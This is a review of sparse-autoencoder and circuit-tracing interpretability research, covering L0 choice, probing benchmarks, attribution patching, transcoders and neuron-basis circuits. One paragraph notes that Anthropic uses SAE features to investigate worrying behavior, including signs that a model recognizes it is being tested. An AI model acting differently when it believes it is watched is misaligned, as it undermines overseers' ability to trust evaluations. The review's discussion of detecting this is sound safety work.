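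According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. To find a better value, they measured how much an SAE's directions overlap on average. In the artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model, the L0 their method picked was also the one at which the SAE's features worked best for classifying text.

Another of their experiments is relevant to Anthropic's recipe, which starts with thousands of active features and slowly reduces the number. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 still learned the true features, while one that started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered. These SAEs used a TopK variant instead of the tanh penalty, so the result supports only the general approach, not Anthropic's particular settings.

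The same paper tests those settings outside Anthropic, because its JumpReLU SAEs followed Anthropic's January 2025 procedure. One author had found DeepMind's original version very hard to train, with L0 barely falling for the first billion tokens. Anthropic's version responded to changes in λ as readily as an L1 SAE. On artificial data it tended to settle near the true L0, though less reliably than an L1 SAE. At high L0, its features were better for classification than those of the TopK variant.

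There may be much more to gain, at least on artificial data. In 2026, one of the creators of SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with about 16,000 known features, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for improvements to SAEs largely on its own. The score for detecting when each feature is active rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching a classifier trained with the right answers. Claude had found a 2010 dictionary-learning paper and adapted its method into an encoder that refines its answer over several steps, instead of the single step in an ordinary SAE. On real language models, that encoder failed at the setting that had worked on the benchmark. With gentler settings, any improvement was too small to tell from noise.

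Another way to judge SAEs is by whether they help with a task that people already care about. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on probing, which means training a simple classifier to read some property of a text from a model's activations. The team collected 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained classifiers on the features of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the earlier JumpReLU paper.

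To make the test fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They compared this practitioner's results with and without SAE features among the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose the SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the SAE option slightly lowered average performance on new examples. The researchers had expected SAEs to help when data was scarce or unbalanced, when some labels were wrong, or when the test examples differed from the training ones, but they found no consistent advantage in any of these cases. SAEs with a higher L0 did better than sparser ones, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would predict, but the researchers had already used the highest L0 available at each size.

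These results count against using SAEs to find things a researcher can already label. They are weaker evidence about how well SAEs can discover things nobody thought to look for, which is how Anthropic uses them. In June 2026, Anthropic described SAEs as valuable for investigating worrying behavior in its models. Researchers look at which features are active in a transcript and may find signs of distress or signs that the model recognizes it is being tested.

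The practical problems it listed had little to do with dead features or shrinkage. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. One experiment averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. On a wrong answer to a simple number puzzle, the ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time using those features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones.

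## Finding a circuit from a single sentence about Michael Jordan

The March note also used SAE features to look for a circuit. Researchers usually did this by choosing a behavior, writing hundreds or thousands of examples of it, and removing or replacing the model's components one by one on each example to see which mattered. Batson, Chen and Jones suggested that an SAE makes much of this unnecessary. Because it has learned its features from the whole range of text that the model handles, researchers might be able to identify the features that matter from a single sentence. They could then learn what those features do in general from the other texts that activate them.

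Anthropic's team tried this on a behavior that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already mapped, which is how a model completes "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of" for about 1,500 athletes. Nanda's group had found three phases. The model gathers the parts of the name on the name's last token, looks up facts about the person there, and later copies the sport to the end of the sentence. Anthropic's team used the sentence "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model with 18 layers, and an SAE for the residual stream at layer 9. The SAE had about 256 times as many features as the stream has dimensions.

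### Scoring every feature at once

To rank the features active on the token "Jordan", the team gave each one an attribution score:

attrᵢ = aᵢ dᵢ · ∇ₓL

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and x is the residual stream at layer 9 on "Jordan". A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and L is the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "golf" at the end of the sentence. The gradient ∇ₓL describes how L responds to small changes in x, and the formula uses it to estimate how much L would fall if the feature's activation dropped to zero. Ablation measures that effect exactly but takes one run of the model per feature, while one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect for every feature.

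Subtracting the golf logit from the basketball logit removes features that favor sports in general. In an invented example with a two-dimensional residual stream, the gradient of the basketball logit is (1, 2) and that of the golf logit is (0, 2), so the gradient of the difference is (1, 0). A basketball feature has direction (1, 0) and activation 3, and a general sports feature has direction (0, 1) and activation 4. On the basketball logit alone, the basketball feature scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the sports feature scores 4 × 2 = 8. On the difference, the basketball feature still scores 3 × 1 = 3, but the sports feature scores 4 × 0 = 0.

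In the real model, one feature ranked clearly above the rest. The texts that activated it most strongly contained words like "layup", "half-court" and "point guard". The team repeated the analysis for Babe Ruth and Serena Williams, and the top features fired on texts about baseball ("Dodgers", "Orioles") and tennis ("WTA"). So the model had already retrieved the sport by layer 9. The basketball feature's encoder also works as a basketball detector, which researchers would otherwise have had to train on labelled examples.

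Some other, less obvious high-scoring features responded to the ends of names such as "Judas Priest", "John Cena" and "Carl Jung". They had high attribution for "Jordan" and "Ruth" but not for "Williams". The team guessed that the model links tennis to the first name "Serena" alone but relies on the full names of the other two athletes. If so, "Serena Smith" should still lead to tennis, while "Michael Smith" should not reliably lead to basketball.

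The team tested this by giving a handful of athletes the surname Smith. The model's prediction stayed the same in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had low attribution for the real name, and got worse where it had high attribution. This supports the idea that early layers join separate tokens into a single name. The test is the most convincing part of the experiment, because the guess came from the features and could easily have been wrong. But changing a surname changes much more than one feature, so the test doesn't isolate what this feature does.

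### From the features to the output

The team then looked for the attention heads that use the basketball feature. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information between tokens. For each head, the team calculated what it would add to the output logits if it copied the feature's direction to the end of the sentence. Many heads promoted basketball over golf, and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The words they promoted most included "basket" and "NBA". When given the baseball or tennis feature, the same heads promoted words related to that sport.

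This fits the last of Nanda's phases, but the calculation uses only the heads' weights and the feature's direction, so it doesn't show whether those heads attend to "Jordan" in this sentence. Because the team had an SAE on only one layer, it couldn't trace how earlier layers produce the basketball feature. It also reported no ablation of the sport features, so its case for their importance relied on the attribution estimate.

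### How far to trust the estimate

Attribution is a variant of attribution patching, which approximates a slower method called activation patching. In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activation with its value from a different prompt and rerun the rest of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test this way on a 1,024-token prompt. They also found two cases where attribution patching overlooks important components.

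One error in the gradient estimate comes from attention, because a head's attention weight levels off near 0 and 1, where the gradient is almost zero. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.9975, and the replacement would cut it to 0.0025. The curve is so flat at 0.9975 that the gradient gives an estimated fall of only about 0.03, when the actual fall is 0.995. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and approximating only the steps after them.

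The other problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. If a component adds 1.0 to the output directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Misestimating the 0.9 as 1.0 would make the component look irrelevant. To fix this, the method repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

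Even with both fixes, Kramár and colleagues recommended using the estimates only to choose candidates and then checking the best ones with real patching. The athlete experiment skipped this check. Still, a missed feature is more of a worry here than a false high score, especially if the feature affects where later heads attend. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features but underestimated those in the earliest layers. Layer 9 of 18 should be fairly safe from this error, though the paper tested other models.

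Ablation can mislead too, because of self-repair, in which the rest of the model partly compensates for a removed component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares what an attention head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head's output is replaced. If the head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3. LayerNorm is one cause, and a small change in its scaling is enough. If the correct logit is 15 and removing the head makes LayerNorm magnify everything else by 2%, the logit regains about 0.3.

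Rushing and Nanda also found that self-repair varies widely between tokens, and that setting a head's output to zero sometimes raises the correct logit. An ablation on a single sentence is therefore a noisy measurement.

### Kobe Bryant and the state capital

Two months after the note, Templeton and colleagues compared attribution with ablation on Claude 3 Sonnet. They calculated attribution at the model's middle layer, then ablated every active feature, one at a time. In their case studies, the correlation between the two was 0.8.

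Anthropic's researchers used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They compared the correct answer, Sacramento, with Albany, the model's most likely alternative. The five features with the largest ablation effects were about Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attribution scores, in a slightly different order.

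Looking only at the most active features would have missed most of these. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active.

Templeton and colleagues then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This suggests attribution found steps needed for the particular question, not just anything related to Bryant.

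The March 2024 Circuits Update calls the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With a different contrast token, the method sometimes found features broadly related to trivia or geography, so the choice of golf in the athlete experiment could also have affected which features it found. On some other prompts, it mostly found features that described the input or output, perhaps because the interesting steps happened in other layers.

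### Training for attribution

An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so nothing in its training ensures that the rest of the model uses its features. In April 2024, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey removed or doubled individual features in a four-layer model and compared the effects with those of other changes to the activations. The preliminary results suggested that features influence the model more than chance would predict.

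In the same issue, Olah and others proposed training for this influence directly:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ + α Σ |fᵢgᵢ| + β |(x − x̂) · ∇ₓM|

M is the language model's prediction loss, gᵢ is its gradient with respect to feature i, and λ, α and β weight the penalties. The first two terms are the usual SAE loss. The α term encourages the SAE to explain each prediction with few features, and the β term penalizes reconstruction errors that would affect the prediction. A feature with activation 5 and a gradient of zero adds nothing to the α term, because changing it slightly wouldn't affect the prediction.

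In a quick test on a one-layer model, the features looked about as good as ordinary ones. The team didn't consider this conclusive and planned to return to the idea. A one-layer model may be a weak test, because its features have few ways to be active without affecting the output.

### Connecting features to each other

The athlete experiment used only one SAE, so it could link features to the output but not to earlier features. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) had linked features to earlier ones in the small Othello model, in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained SAEs on the token embeddings and on the output of every attention layer and every MLP, the block that contains a layer's neurons. In one game, they traced a feature meaning "c-3 is mine" to three earlier features acting together: "d-2 is mine", "c-2 is theirs" and "b-4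 is the current move".

Neurons are nonlinear, so He and colleagues had to hold part of each neuron's calculation fixed at its value in that game, and the link could be different in another game. Anthropic's team also thought that sparser SAEs might give clearer circuits that better predicted the effects of ablation.

Anthropic's January 2024 update had already described a way around the nonlinearity, which is to train a sparse network to predict activations at a later point in the model instead of reconstructing the ones it receives. The team tried predicting the neurons' outputs from their inputs, the MLP's output from the residual stream before it, and an attention layer's output from its input. The two MLP versions produced interpretable features, though the team couldn't yet tell whether they were better than an SAE's. The attention version was at a very early stage.

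A network that predicts an MLP's output from its input is now called a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, credited Templeton and colleagues' January item as one of two sources of the idea, and developed it into a method for finding circuits. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one on the same token is:

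earlier feature's activation × (earlier feature's decoder direction · later feature's encoder vector)

The dot product is the same for every sentence, so only the activation depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 and an activation of 10 contributes 5. With SAE features on either side of an MLP, the strength of the link can also change with the input, so researchers might find that a Polish surname feature activates a later feature in one sentence without learning whether it does so in others.

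Transcoder features seemed no harder to understand than SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features.

### Michael Jordan again

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) returned to the same sentence, again with an 18-layer model. It used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder was trained with a JumpReLU and a tanh penalty, and the largest version for this model had 10 million features. When that version replaced all the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts.

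For a given prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, so that the output matches exactly. They then draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. The model completed the Jordan sentence with "basketball" with 65% confidence, and the graph had two main paths:

- The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for naming a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports.
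- Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activate basketball features, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit.

The 2024 experiment was unlikely to find the general sports path, because it covered only the token "Jordan" and subtracted golf to exclude general sports features. The Jordan features also affected the basketball logit directly through attention heads, as the 2024 experiment had suggested. One feature in layer 1 already responded to the token pair "Michael Jordan", which fits the idea that early layers combine the tokens of a name.

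Ameisen and colleagues also ran the kind of intervention missing in 2024. Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features had a large effect on the basketball logit and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups act through parallel paths. Suppressing the basketball features also had a large effect. However, the researchers had grouped the features by hand, and the Jordan group included a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". They also typically chose the range of layers where an intervention worked best. The results therefore support the circuit's broad outline more than its details.

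The graph doesn't explain why any attention head attends to "Jordan", because the method keeps each head's attention fixed and traces only what the head copies. On some prompts, this leaves out the main step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that in many such cases their graphs were essentially useless.

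Starting from one sentence can also make a feature appear to do a computation that it doesn't do. In Goodfire's outside replication, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and drew a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted years above about 12, so it seemed to compare the two years. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the feature still promoted mostly the same years, and could favor 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

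### Circuits made of neurons

The March note assumed that features are better building blocks for circuits than neurons, and early comparisons supported this. Marks and colleagues tested how models match verbs to singular or plural subjects. About 100 SAE features and error terms explained most of the behavior in Pythia-70M, and about 500 explained most of it in Gemma 2 2B. Explaining half of the behavior with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B.

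*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that much of this gap came from how researchers had made the comparison. Marks and colleagues had used "neuron" for any single number in a layer's output, but each number in an MLP's output mixes contributions from all of the MLP's neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, before the MLP mixes them, and needed about 100 times fewer units on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

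A better attribution method finally made the neuron circuits about as small and accurate as those built from SAE features. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed for a given input, much as He and colleagues had done for Othello, and needs one backward pass instead of the earlier method's ten. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the verb behavior almost perfectly.

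Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question much like the one about Kobe Bryant. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

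These results weaken the note's case for SAEs, but not its case for starting from a single sentence. Arora and colleagues traced the Texas circuit from one question without training an SAE or a transcoder. But they relied on existing descriptions of the neurons, which language models had generated in an earlier project by some of the same researchers. The 2024 team similarly relied on examples of text that activated each feature.

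A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Human raters in Marks and colleagues' study found SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons, although the comparison again used the study's broader definition of a neuron. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Even among the 23 neurons they selected, one that helps the model say "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'".
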